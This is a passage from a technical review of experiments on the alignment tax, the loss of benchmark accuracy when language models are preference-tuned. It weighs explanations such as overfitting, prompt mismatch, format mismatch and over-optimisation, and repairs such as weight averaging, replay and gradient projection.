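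These figures include the effect of supervised fine-tuning, so they don't measure the alignment tax. The pretrained models' prompts also included solved examples, while the Instruct models' prompts did not. With Olmo 3's public checkpoints, one could repeat the counts for the DPO step alone.

The study offers some evidence about prompt mismatch. Three of its models started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and were trained on large sets of worked reasoning. The one trained only on code lost 17.7% of the answers and gained 6.7%. The two trained on a mixture of subjects lost 12.6% and 8.4%, and gained 7.7% and 9.7%. The model with the narrower training lost more, as we would expect if prompt mismatch caused the losses. But models trained on code often put their answers inside Python programs, where the grader could miss them.

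To handle such cases, Harmon and colleagues used a second language model to extract the answers. This reduced the score drop for the worst outlier, a mathematics model, but didn't change the overall trends. However, the second model had access to the correct answer, so it may have accepted ambiguous replies as correct.

### Changing one cause at a time

After confirming a drop, the evaluator can train several versions of the model that differ in only one respect. With a budget of 40,000 training examples, a simple design needs three runs.

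| Run | Different chat pairs | Different benchmark-like pairs | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40,000 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 4,000 | 0 | 10 |
| C | 36,000 | 4,000 | 1 |

All three runs make the same number of updates, because otherwise a comparison between a small and a large data set couldn't separate the effect of memorisation from the effect of how far the model has moved. If B loses more than A, repetition did the extra damage, which points to overfitting. If C loses less than A, the missing prompts caused part of the loss.

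Testing for format mismatch requires no further training. The evaluator can regrade run A's answers with a more lenient rule, or add solved examples to the prompt, as in the DROP comparison. Singh regraded a fixed set of GSM8K answers, changing only the rule for finding the final number in each, and accuracy rose from 23.2% to 56.6%.

Over-optimisation takes the most work to test, because people would have to rate answers from successive checkpoints of run A to show whether the benchmark losses begin when quality peaks. Less demanding experiments, such as OpenAI's stronger KL penalty, can rule out some explanations but not others. Neither of the DPO experiments below follows the whole design.

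### Which comparisons do the damage

*Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models*, by Kim, Lian and colleagues (2026), varies the preference pairs and keeps the training method fixed. The pairs come from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of human comparisons of answers for helpfulness and harmlessness. The main model is Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which Meta had already preference-tuned, so the experiment measures the alignment tax of a further round of tuning.

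Kim and colleagues gave every pair three risk scores. The first uses the reference margin, which is the average log-probability per token of the chosen answer minus that of the rejected one, both under the reference model:

$$\text{reference margin}=\ell(y_w)-\ell(y_l),\qquad \ell(y)=\frac{\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}{n(y)}$$

Here $n(y)$ is the number of tokens in answer $y$. Unlike the preference margin, this quantity uses only the model from before tuning, and it shows which answer that model favoured and how strongly. The risk score grows with the size of the margin in either direction, but a positive margin counts three times as much as a negative one. A margin of +0.4 gives a score of 0.3, and a margin of −0.4 gives 0.1.

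The second score is the difference in length between the two answers. The third is word similarity, which measures how much vocabulary a pair's prompt and chosen answer share with the benchmarks, giving rare words more weight. For each score, Kim and colleagues sorted the pairs into fifths and trained a separate model on each fifth. The table gives the average tax, in points, on MMLU, IFEval, ARC-Challenge, HumanEval and GSM8K, with the gain in accuracy on held-out preferences in brackets.

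| Fifth of the data | Reference margin | Length difference | Word similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest score | 0.08 (3.33) | 0.38 (3.20) | 0.95 (3.80) |
| Second | 0.37 (3.46) | 0.82 (2.95) | 1.43 (3.93) |
| Third | 0.52 (4.02) | 1.77 (2.26) | 0.73 (3.42) |
| Fourth | 0.84 (3.33) | 1.35 (3.20) | 0.84 (2.61) |
| Highest score | 3.48 (1.75) | 2.19 (3.12) | 0.85 (1.67) |

The reference margin makes the clearest difference. Training on the fifth of preference pairs with the highest margins lowered benchmark scores over forty times as much as training on the fifth with the lowest, but improved preference accuracy the least. So learning the preferences does not fully explain the tax here.

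DPO's preference margin starts at zero on every pair, so at first DPO pushes as hard on pairs the model already ranks correctly as on pairs it ranks wrongly. Pushing on the correctly ranked pairs changes the model's parameters but teaches it little, which is consistent with the over-optimisation explanation.

Each fifth of the data had the same number of pairs, and the model trained on each for three passes, so repetition alone can't explain the difference. Overfitting is still possible, because the highest fifth also includes pairs in which the model strongly favoured the rejected answer, and some of those may be mislabelled. Memorising those mistakes would also do a lot of damage for little gain. Accuracy on the training pairs would help settle this, but Kim and colleagues report accuracy only for held-out pairs.

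The length result suggests that style matters too. Suppose the chosen answer has 200 tokens and the rejected one 100, and tuning raises the log-probability of every token in both by 0.01. The chosen answer gains 2 and the rejected one gains 1, so the preference margin improves although the model has learned nothing about quality. DPO can increase the margin more in this way when the pairs differ more in length. The drop in benchmark scores rose from 0.38 to 2.19 points across the fifths, though not steadily. Either over-optimisation or format mismatch could produce that pattern, and separate results for each benchmark might have shown which one did.

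Word similarity made almost no difference to the tax. If a lack of benchmark-like prompts caused the losses, the least similar fifth should have lost the most, but it lost about as much as the most similar fifth. This would count against prompt mismatch if word similarity measured it well, but there are several reasons to think it doesn't.

All five groups come from the same collection of chats. The most similar fifth may contain more numbers or mentions of school subjects, but few of its prompts are likely to resemble a GSM8K problem or a Python function to complete. The experiment therefore compares degrees of mismatch and has no group whose prompts closely match the benchmarks. Shared words are also weak evidence of a shared task, since a chat about splitting a restaurant bill can use the words of an arithmetic problem without requiring any arithmetic.

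Averaging over the benchmarks also hides which benchmark a pair resembles. A pair that looks like practice for GSM8K, with a similarity of 0.5 to the mathematics questions and zero to the other four benchmarks, would average 0.1 if each benchmark supplied a fifth of the texts. A pair with a similarity of 0.1 to all five would have the same average, even though it doesn't look like practice for GSM8K.

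### More data, more loss

Kim and colleagues also compared the full data sets with small samples. For the harmlessness set, 5% of the 42,537 pairs is about 2,127. One sample was random. Another was chosen with Selective DPO, an existing method that trains auxiliary models on parts of the data and keeps the held-out pairs they predict best. These pairs are labeled "easiest" in the table, which shows changes in points.

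| Benchmark | Score before | Full set | Random 5% | Easiest 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 68.78 | −3.1 | −1.1 | −3.9 |
| IFEval | 80.55 | −6.4 | −1.2 | −12.0 |
| ARC-Challenge | 83.62 | −3.8 | −0.4 | −1.5 |
| HumanEval | 66.46 | −5.5 | −0.6 | −1.8 |
| GSM8K | 84.91 | −8.3 | −2.1 | −7.8 |
| Average | 76.86 | −5.4 | −1.1 | −5.4 |
| Held-out preference accuracy | 45.25 | +8.7 | +7.0 | +10.5 |

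A random sample has the same mixture of prompts as the full set, and every run made three passes over its data. Overfitting normally shrinks with more data of the same kind, but here twenty times as much data made the drop in scores five times as large. This is evidence against overfitting to too few comparisons. It fits explanations in which the drop grows as tuning moves the model further, including prompt mismatch and over-optimisation.

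Training length confounds the comparison. With 128 pairs per update, training took about 1,000 updates on the full set but only 50 on the sample, which may be too few for a model to memorise much.

The easiest pairs provide a better test. Training on them also took only 50 updates, yet it lowered scores as much as training on the full set, so the amount of training doesn't fully explain the loss. Memorised labelling errors are a poor explanation too, because the auxiliary models could predict these labels without having trained on them, so few are likely to be wrong. The easiest pairs probably all push the model in a similar direction, which would change it quickly, and the 12-point loss on IFEval suggests a change in how it responds to instructions. These pairs may also cover a narrower range of prompts than the random sample, so prompt mismatch remains possible.

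Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct lost less with every set, and the random sample again lowered its average the least. The average fell by 0.7 points after training on the random sample, 1.5 points after the full harmlessness set, and 3.4 points after the easiest pairs.

Kim and colleagues report one run for each setting and no confidence intervals. The word-similarity column gives a rough idea of the uncertainty. If similarity has no effect, the spread of its five results, from 0.7 to 1.4 points, is due to chance. The largest contrasts, such as 5.4 against 1.1, are well beyond that spread. HumanEval has only 164 problems, so the 5.5-point fall there is a difference of nine problems.

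### Eight runs on three tasks

Yuan measured the overfitting gap directly. The starting model was Qwen3.5-4B after supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on 862 examples about American company filings. Yuan then trained it with DPO on 549 preference pairs and held back another 98. In 378 of the training pairs, the chosen answer was an analysis of about 200 words, and the rejected one was a version cut to half the length, without its figures and dates. In the other 171, both answers were JSON instructions to a software tool, and the rejected one named the wrong tool. The loss also included an SFT term that trained the model to reproduce the chosen answers.

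Each of the three tests had 160 questions. In the extraction test, the model had to find a company's stock symbol, the section and the date in a passage from a filing. In the JSON test, it had to write a tool instruction. In the routing test, it had to classify a user's request by replying with one of five labels.

Before the main runs, Yuan set an equivalence margin of ±5 points. A task passed only if two 90% intervals, one for variation between seeds and one for variation between questions, fell inside the margin and at least seven of the eight seeds also fell inside it individually.

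| Task | In the preference pairs? | Before | After | Change | 90% interval, seeds | 90% interval, questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction | No | 97.50 | 96.95 | −0.55 | −2.07 to +0.98 | −1.80 to +0.86 |
| JSON | Yes | 98.75 | 95.23 | −3.52 | −4.56 to −2.47 | −5.31 to −1.95 |
| Routing | No | 93.75 | 63.59 | −30.16 | −35.65 to −24.66 | −34.92 to −25.47 |

Extraction passed. The JSON result shows why evaluators need to test for both a difference and equivalence. Neither of its intervals includes zero, so the loss is real, but one extends just beyond the 5-point margin, so the result doesn't establish equivalence.

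Over the eight runs, extraction lost 22 correct answers and gained 15, while JSON lost 45 and gained none. The starting model made only two mistakes on the JSON test, so it had almost no room for gains. Five questions accounted for 28 of the 45 JSON losses, so treating the losses as independent would overstate the precision of the result.

Memorisation doesn't explain the routing collapse. At the end of training, the average preference margin was 7.12 on the training pairs and 6.98 on the held-out ones, so what the model had learned applied almost equally well to pairs it had never seen. Routing also fell before the model had seen any pair twice. One pass through the data took about 69 updates, and routing had already lost 12 points, about 40% of the eventual loss, after 24 to 30 updates. Some of that early damage may come from starting at the full learning rate without a warm-up.

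The small gap between the two margins doesn't rule out over-optimisation. Nobody judged whether the model's prose answers improved or got worse as the margin grew, so the experiment can't show when real quality peaked.

Missing prompts can't be the whole explanation, because the preference pairs contained neither extraction nor routing tasks and only routing collapsed. JSON tasks did appear in the pairs, yet their score fell more than extraction's. But extraction had two kinds of indirect practice that routing lacked. At least 81 of its 160 questions concerned the same company and filing section as some preference pair, and its answers were in JSON, like the tool instructions. The result therefore rules out only a simple version of prompt mismatch, in which scores fall equally on every missing task.

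Answer format explains part of the routing loss. By the end, 10.6% of replies began with something other than a valid label, often an invented one such as "TOTAL_REVENUES_2023_Q2". Another 25.8% gave a valid label that was wrong. The starting model's total error rate was 6.25%, so invalid labels account for at most about 11 of the 30 points lost, and most of the new errors were valid labels for the wrong category.

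On the extraction task, strict grading made accuracy appear to collapse partway through training. When the preference margin had reached about 3, exact matching gave an average score of 61.6%, while a grader that accepted equivalent answers gave 98.8%. The model had begun to write "1" where the reference answer was "Item 1", which accounted for 69 of the 72 apparent errors in the run that Yuan examined most closely. The model had largely stopped doing this by the end of training, but an evaluator who used exact matching and tested only that middle checkpoint would have reported a tax of more than 30 points.

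Yuan wrote the lenient rule after seeing the problem in a pilot run but finalized it before the main runs, so Yuan is unlikely to have adjusted it to suit the final result. Software that needs the exact string "Item 1" would still have failed at the middle checkpoint.

Yuan suggests that routing suffered most because its output, a bare label, is least like the long prose preferred in the training pairs. Three tasks are too few to test this, since extraction differs from routing in format, subject matter and overlap with the training pairs all at once. The experiment also covers only one small model in one specialised field, adjusts just 0.034% of the model's parameters, and uses synthetic pairs in which the preferred and rejected responses are easy to tell apart.

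The most important missing control is a run without the SFT term. That term trains the model directly on the chosen answers, most of which are long analyses, so it could have damaged routing even without the preference comparisons. One set of runs with DPO alone and another with only supervised fine-tuning on the chosen answers would separate the two effects. If the runs with only fine-tuning also lost 30 points on routing, the loss would not be an effect of learning from preferences.

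## Repairs and what their success shows about the cause

Few researchers have run controls of this kind, but many have published methods for reducing the tax, and each method can serve as an experiment. If changing one thing about the training or the finished model recovers some of the lost score, that thing may have contributed to the loss. This inference is often weak, because methods that have little in common can recover about the same amount.

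### Losses measured from the SFT model

*Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, by Yong Lin, Hangyu Lin and colleagues (2024), compares about ten repairs in one set-up. The researchers chose OpenLLaMA-3B, partly because its pretraining text is public, and fine-tuned it on ShareGPT, a collection of users' conversations with ChatGPT. They then tuned it on Anthropic's comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness, mainly by rejection sampling. In each of ten rounds, the model wrote 32 answers to each of 2,048 prompts, and they fine-tuned it on the answers that the reward model scored highest. They also ran PPO and DPO. They measured drops in benchmark scores relative to the ShareGPT-tuned model, so supervised fine-tuning can't account for any of them.

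*Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* reports that as the reward rose, scores on reading comprehension (SQuAD and DROP) and French-to-English translation kept falling. Accuracy on a group of multiple-choice tests, labeled "common sense" in the paper, rose at first and fell later. The paper's graphs span about 7 F1 points for reading comprehension but only about 1.4 points of accuracy for common sense. InstructGPT's drops in benchmark scores followed the same pattern.

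The reading scores are all very low, between about 11% and 18% F1, which suggests a format problem. If every reference answer were three words long and every reply contained it, an F1 of 18% would mean replies of about 30 words, and 11% would mean about 52. Some of the loss could come from longer replies, and a repair that shortened them would appear to restore reading ability even if the model had never lost it.

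### Averaging the weights before and after tuning

The repair that worked best needs no further training. It averages each weight in the SFT model with the same weight in the tuned model:

$$\theta_{\text{avg}}=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_0+\alpha\,\theta$$

Here $\theta_0$ stands for the SFT model's weights, $\theta$ for the tuned model's, and $\alpha$ is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose a model has two weights, and tuning moves them from (0.50, −0.20) to (0.70, −0.30). With $\alpha=0.5$ the averaged model has weights (0.60, −0.25), and with $\alpha=0.2$ it has (0.54, −0.22).

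Every repair has a setting that trades reward for benchmark scores, so Yong Lin and colleagues plotted that trade-off as a curve for each. They stopped training early, after 2, 4, 6 or 8 rounds. They penalised changes in the weights or in the model's outputs. They also tried low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which restricts the change in each weight matrix to a product of two much smaller matrices. All these methods reduced the tax but gave up some reward. At a given reward, averaging kept higher benchmark scores than nearly all the others.

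In separate PPO runs with KL penalties of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2, a stronger penalty prevented some of the forgetting, but averaging offered a much better trade-off. The comparison leaves out weaker penalties because PPO became unstable and the model collapsed.

They recommend $\alpha=0.2$, which they found reduced the tax without lowering the reward. By their formula, this model keeps only a fifth of the change that tuning made, so the other four fifths would have been unnecessary for the reward. If 0.2 is really the SFT model's share, the model keeps four fifths of the change, and the result is much less surprising.

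### Averaging only the lower layers

Yong Lin and colleagues also split the model's 26 layers into three blocks and averaged one block at a time, keeping the tuned weights in the other two. Averaging the lowest block, layers 1 to 8, raised both the reward and the benchmark scores, whether the model had been tuned with rejection sampling, DPO or PPO. At least some of the change that tuning made to those layers therefore helped neither the reward nor the benchmark scores.

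Their explanation uses a simplified classifier. Two models each rely on $n$ features of the input, of which they share $n_o$, and any feature can fail. If the two tasks are alike, their formula makes the averaged model as accurate as a single model with

$$\frac{2n^2}{n+n_o}$$

features. With 20 features each and 10 in common, that is about 27. If the tasks have nothing in common, averaging doesn't bring this benefit. They argue that the lower layers represent things that every task needs, such as the meanings of words, so averaging helps most there. On this account, averaging combines strengths that neither model had alone, so a score could recover without averaging having undone whatever lowered it.

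The result led them to use a separate ratio for each of three blocks of layers. They fixed the mean of the three ratios, then adjusted them, without using benchmark data, so that the merged model gave high probability to the tuned model's own best-scoring answers. Separate ratios worked better than a single ratio for all layers. With six or nine blocks, the reward rose further but reading comprehension fell, so even nine adjustable numbers were enough to overfit the reward.

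When the method was applied to Zephyr-7B-β, a Mistral model tuned with DPO, reading comprehension rose from 37.5 to 38.9 F1 and translation from 36.6 to 37.2 BLEU. The AlpacaEval win rate, as judged by GPT-4, rose from 8.1% to 9.3%.

### Why a successful average doesn't identify the cause

When weight averaging restores a benchmark score with little loss of reward, the recovery alone doesn't show that the preferences required only part of the weight change. Suppose benchmark damage grows with the square of the distance the weights move, as it does near a peak in the score, while the reward grows in proportion to the distance. Moving the weights halfway back then removes three quarters of the damage and only half of the reward gain, even if every part of the change served the preferences.

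Early stopping should bring the same advantage, because it also limits how far the parameters move. Averaging did better than early stopping, so it probably removed some changes that contributed little to the reward. Those changes could have come from over-training, if late updates fitted quirks of the comparisons or the reward model, or from interference, if updates that helped with the tuning prompts also changed parameters that translation relies on.

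An independent judge could help separate these two possibilities. If the judge prefers the averaged model to the tuned one, the tuned model had probably gone past its peak, as over-optimisation predicts. If the judge prefers the tuned model, the change that averaging removed had improved the responses, and the benchmark loss was a side effect of it. Zephyr's small gain on AlpacaEval points to over-optimisation, although averaging can also improve a model that was never over-optimised.

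Results differed for other models. In *Online Merging Optimizers for Boosting Rewards and Mitigating Tax in Alignment*, Lu, Yu and colleagues (2024) tuned three models with DPO on UltraFeedback and merged each with its SFT model in three ways. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen1.5 model, DPO had raised the AlpacaEval score from 10.7 to 11.7, and merging lowered it by 1.4 to 1.7 points, below its level before DPO. For Llama 3 8B, merging raised the score by at most 0.2 points. The change that merging discards is evidently useful in some models and unnecessary in others.

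### Why replay did worse than in InstructGPT

Mixing pretraining text into PPO, known as replay, recovered most of InstructGPT's losses. In *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, replay beat averaging the model's weights from before and after RLHF on reading comprehension, but did worse on common sense and translation. OpenAI compared replay with no replay, while the later paper compared it with averaging, the best alternative, so the two results conflict less than they seem to. OpenAI's few-shot results also showed replay restoring performance more fully on SQuADv2, a reading comprehension benchmark, than on translation.

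The amounts of text also differ. Yong Lin and colleagues had 400 million tokens of tuning data and replayed up to four times as much, adjusting the strength of replay only through the amount of text. OpenAI used eight passages per prompt and also gave the pretraining loss extra weight. Four passages per prompt had often been too few to stop that loss from rising, so even the strongest replay setting Lin and colleagues used may have been too weak. The comparison is inexact, however, because one experiment measured replay in tokens and the other in passages per prompt, and their training methods also differed.

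Yong Lin and colleagues instead blame poor coverage: OpenLLaMA's pretraining text has 1.2 trillion tokens, so a small random sample may contain little that exercises a particular ability. They report replaying 0.01% of that text in one place and 0.03% in another, but the 1.6 billion tokens they replayed are 0.13% of it. Low coverage can't be the whole explanation, because OpenAI's two million passages were also a small fraction of GPT-3's training text. Replaying the same amount of text, but choosing passages similar to the failing benchmarks, would test the coverage explanation. If translation scores recovered, tasks missing from the replayed text would be a better explanation for the drop than too little restraint during tuning.

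### Merging at every training step

Lu and colleagues suspected that a single merge at the end comes too late, so they built merging into the optimiser. Each step becomes

$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t+(1-\alpha)\,F(\Delta_t)+\alpha\,F(\theta_0-\theta_{\text{base}})$$

where $\Delta_t$ is the ordinary update, $\theta_0$ the SFT model and $\theta_{\text{base}}$ the pretrained model. In the version that worked best, the function $F$ sets most entries to zero at random. The last term is a very small nudge ($\alpha$ was best at about $5\times10^{-7}$) in the direction in which SFT had moved the weights. It doesn't pull the model back to the SFT checkpoint, as averaging does. Training still worked when $F$ discarded 99.95% of each update, so much of an ordinary update seems to be redundant, although different entries survive at each step.

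Compared with ordinary DPO, this version raised the benchmark average by 0.5, 1.1 and 1.3 points on the three models, and also raised their AlpacaEval scores. But there was hardly any tax to repair, because ordinary DPO had left the average unchanged in the smallest model and raised it in the other two. It had lowered scores only in some categories, such as reading comprehension, which fell by 1.4 points in the smallest model.

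The largest gain, on Llama 3 8B, came from agent tasks (+3.0) and code-switching, in which replies slip into another language (+6.6). The other five categories showed no change on average. Slipping into another language is mainly a fault in how the model answers, so this gain is poor evidence that the method preserves knowledge. With IPO instead of DPO, merging at every step lowered the benchmark average by about a point.

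Lu and colleagues also weakened DPO's KL penalty in stages on the 7-billion-parameter model. At $\beta=0.001$, its score on MT-Bench, where GPT-4 rates chat answers out of ten, fell to 6.25, below the SFT model's 6.97. Its benchmark average fell too, as would be expected from over-optimisation. Prompt mismatch can also explain the benchmark loss, but not the worse chat answers. With the merging optimiser, the MT-Bench score stayed above 6.9 at the same $\beta$.

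### Calibration, and merged models that beat both parents

Post-training can also damage calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. Evaluators usually measure it by sorting answers into bins by confidence and computing the expected calibration error,

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_b\frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\text{accuracy}_b-\text{confidence}_b\big|$$

where $n_b$ of the $N$ answers fall in bin $b$. A model that is 90% confident on every question and right on 40% of them has an error of 0.5.

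Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, compared pretrained models with their official instruction-tuned versions on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options per question. Accuracy rose in three of the seven models and fell in four, changing by at most 3 points in each. Calibration got much worse in all seven. For example, Gemma 3 12B's calibration error rose from 0.02 to 0.53.

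This loss can happen without the model losing any knowledge. Dividing all of a model's logits by the same constant can lower its confidence without changing which option ranks first, so it can't improve accuracy, whereas merging sometimes did. The table shows merges of the two Gemma 3 12B models. Hu and colleagues interpolated along an arc instead of a straight line, but straight-line averages gave almost the same results. ToxiGen tests whether a model produces toxic text, and a higher score is safer. All columns except calibration error are percentages.

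| Instruct model's share | MMLU-Pro | Calibration error | MATH, hardest level | IFEval | ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (pretrained) | 42.4 | 0.02 | 16.3 | 19.4 | 43.2 |
| 0.4 | 44.3 | 0.22 | 38.8 | 40.7 | 43.3 |
| 0.7 | 43.2 | 0.35 | 48.5 | 55.5 | 54.6 |
| 0.9 | 41.4 | 0.43 | 55.1 | 76.2 | 58.2 |
| 1 (instruct) | 39.8 | 0.53 | 55.8 | 77.1 | 86.4 |

At a share of 0.4, the merged model is more accurate on MMLU-Pro than either parent and has less than half the instruct model's calibration error. Hu and colleagues call such points "sweet spots", but the term fits only the two measures they chose. The same model loses almost half of the instruct model's IFEval score and a third of its score on difficult mathematics.

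The safety scores give a stronger reason not to treat the discarded weight change as surplus. Restoring a tenth of the pretrained weights lowered the IFEval score by less than a point but the ToxiGen score by 28 points. Qwen 2.5 7B lost 25 points in the same test. A developer who judged the merge only by instruction following would conclude that the last tenth of the change hardly mattered.

Combining the features of two models could explain why a merged model scores higher than both parents, as in the simplified classifier above, but recovering a lost ability can't. If combining features is the cause, a merge may raise a benchmark score by more than the tax, or even when there was no tax, so the size of the gain doesn't measure the damage. These experiments also cover all of post-training, so they don't show how much of the calibration loss came from preference tuning.

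Merging has since become a standard tool. *EpiCaR* (2026) uses Hu and colleagues' approach as a baseline for a method that improves calibration during training. *Wolof-Adapted Industry-Ready Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) compares several mixtures of the base, SFT and DPO models and settles on equal thirds.

### Removing the harmful part of each update

Averaging shrinks the whole weight change. Projection methods try to remove only the part that affects general abilities. In *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compute gradients on a small set of general examples and subtract from each safety update the component that lies along them:

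$$\tilde g=g-U\,(U^\top g)$$

Here $g$ is the safety gradient, and the columns of $U$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the general gradients. In the earlier two-parameter example, the tuning gradient is (3, 4) and the benchmark gradient is (2, −2). Projection changes the tuning gradient to (3.5, 3.5), which has no overlap with the benchmark gradient and still makes 98% of the original progress on the tuning objective. Projection would also remove a positive overlap, and the alignment bonus that came with it.

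Sun and colleagues tuned two finished assistants on 10,000 safety examples and compared projection with other repairs. The table gives their DPO results for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. StrongREJECT measures how well a model resists harmful requests, and higher scores are safer. Replay here means mixing in 10,000 general examples from UltraFeedback, not pretraining text.

| Model | StrongREJECT | MMLU | IFEval | Safety gain kept | IFEval loss recovered |
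|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 56.6 | 71.1 | 67.3 | – | – |
| DPO | 97.7 | 66.2 | 41.2 | 100% | 0% |
| DPO, averaged | 73.2 | 70.4 | 63.4 | 40% | 85% |
| DPO with LoRA | 87.4 | 69.6 | 59.0 | 75% | 68% |
| DPO with replay | 57.3 | 71.4 | 64.5 | 2% | 89% |
| DPO with projection | 85.9 | 71.6 | 63.8 | 71% | 87% |

All four repairs recovered at least two thirds of a 26-point loss on IFEval. They work in quite different ways, so each one's success, taken alone, could support a different explanation of the loss. The safety column is needed to tell them apart. Replay protected IFEval but left almost no safety gain on this test, so it may have worked largely by preventing the model from learning the new behaviour. Projection and LoRA kept most of the gain. But each repair is reported at only one setting, and a lighter average or less replay might have preserved more of the gain.

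The paper's headline measure exaggerates the advantage of projection. It averages percentage changes over ten tests, and for this model it rises from 4.5% with plain DPO to 24.9% with projection. Almost three quarters of that improvement comes from SimpleQA, a test of factual recall, on which the model scored 0.25% with plain DPO and 3.05% with projection. Because the model scored only 1.9% before preference tuning, small differences in its score become large percentage changes. Sun and colleagues advise readers to rely on the individual scores.

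Their ablations provide better evidence about the cause. On Qwen 2.5 7B, DPO lowered the SimpleQA score from 3.3% to 1.6%. Projecting away from a gradient computed on examples about truthfulness brought it back to 3.2%, but using examples about helpfulness brought it only to 1.9%. If the projection worked only by restraining training in general, both sets should have helped about equally. The protection instead depended on the ability the examples represented, as one would expect if the safety updates interfered with particular abilities. The differences are small and come from one benchmark, and the researchers don't claim that interference is the only cause of the tax.

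Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*, apply a stricter condition during reinforcement learning for safety. They run general text through the original model and record the vectors that enter each weight matrix $W$. If $K$ holds those vectors as columns, they allow only changes $\Delta$ for which $\Delta K=0$, so that

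$$(W+\Delta)K=WK$$

and the layer's output on that text stays the same. Suppose a layer takes two numbers as input and the second is always zero on general text. Training may then change the weights that multiply the second number but not those that multiply the first. Real inputs rarely leave a direction completely unused, so Niu and colleagues treat directions with very little activity as free. The guarantee is therefore approximate, and it covers only text that resembles the sample.

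They also dropped the KL penalty. The model became safer, with almost no loss on seven general benchmarks. Nothing in this method keeps the model close to its reference on the safety prompts, so it can still overfit them or exploit the reward. The projection only limits how much the resulting changes affect other kinds of text. Its success is good evidence that the tax spreads through parameters that different tasks share. It doesn't show what produced the harmful updates, because memorised comparisons, an over-optimised reward and sound preferences on a narrow set of prompts could all do damage through shared parameters. Selecting the preference pairs, as Kim and colleagues did, acts on the source of the updates instead.
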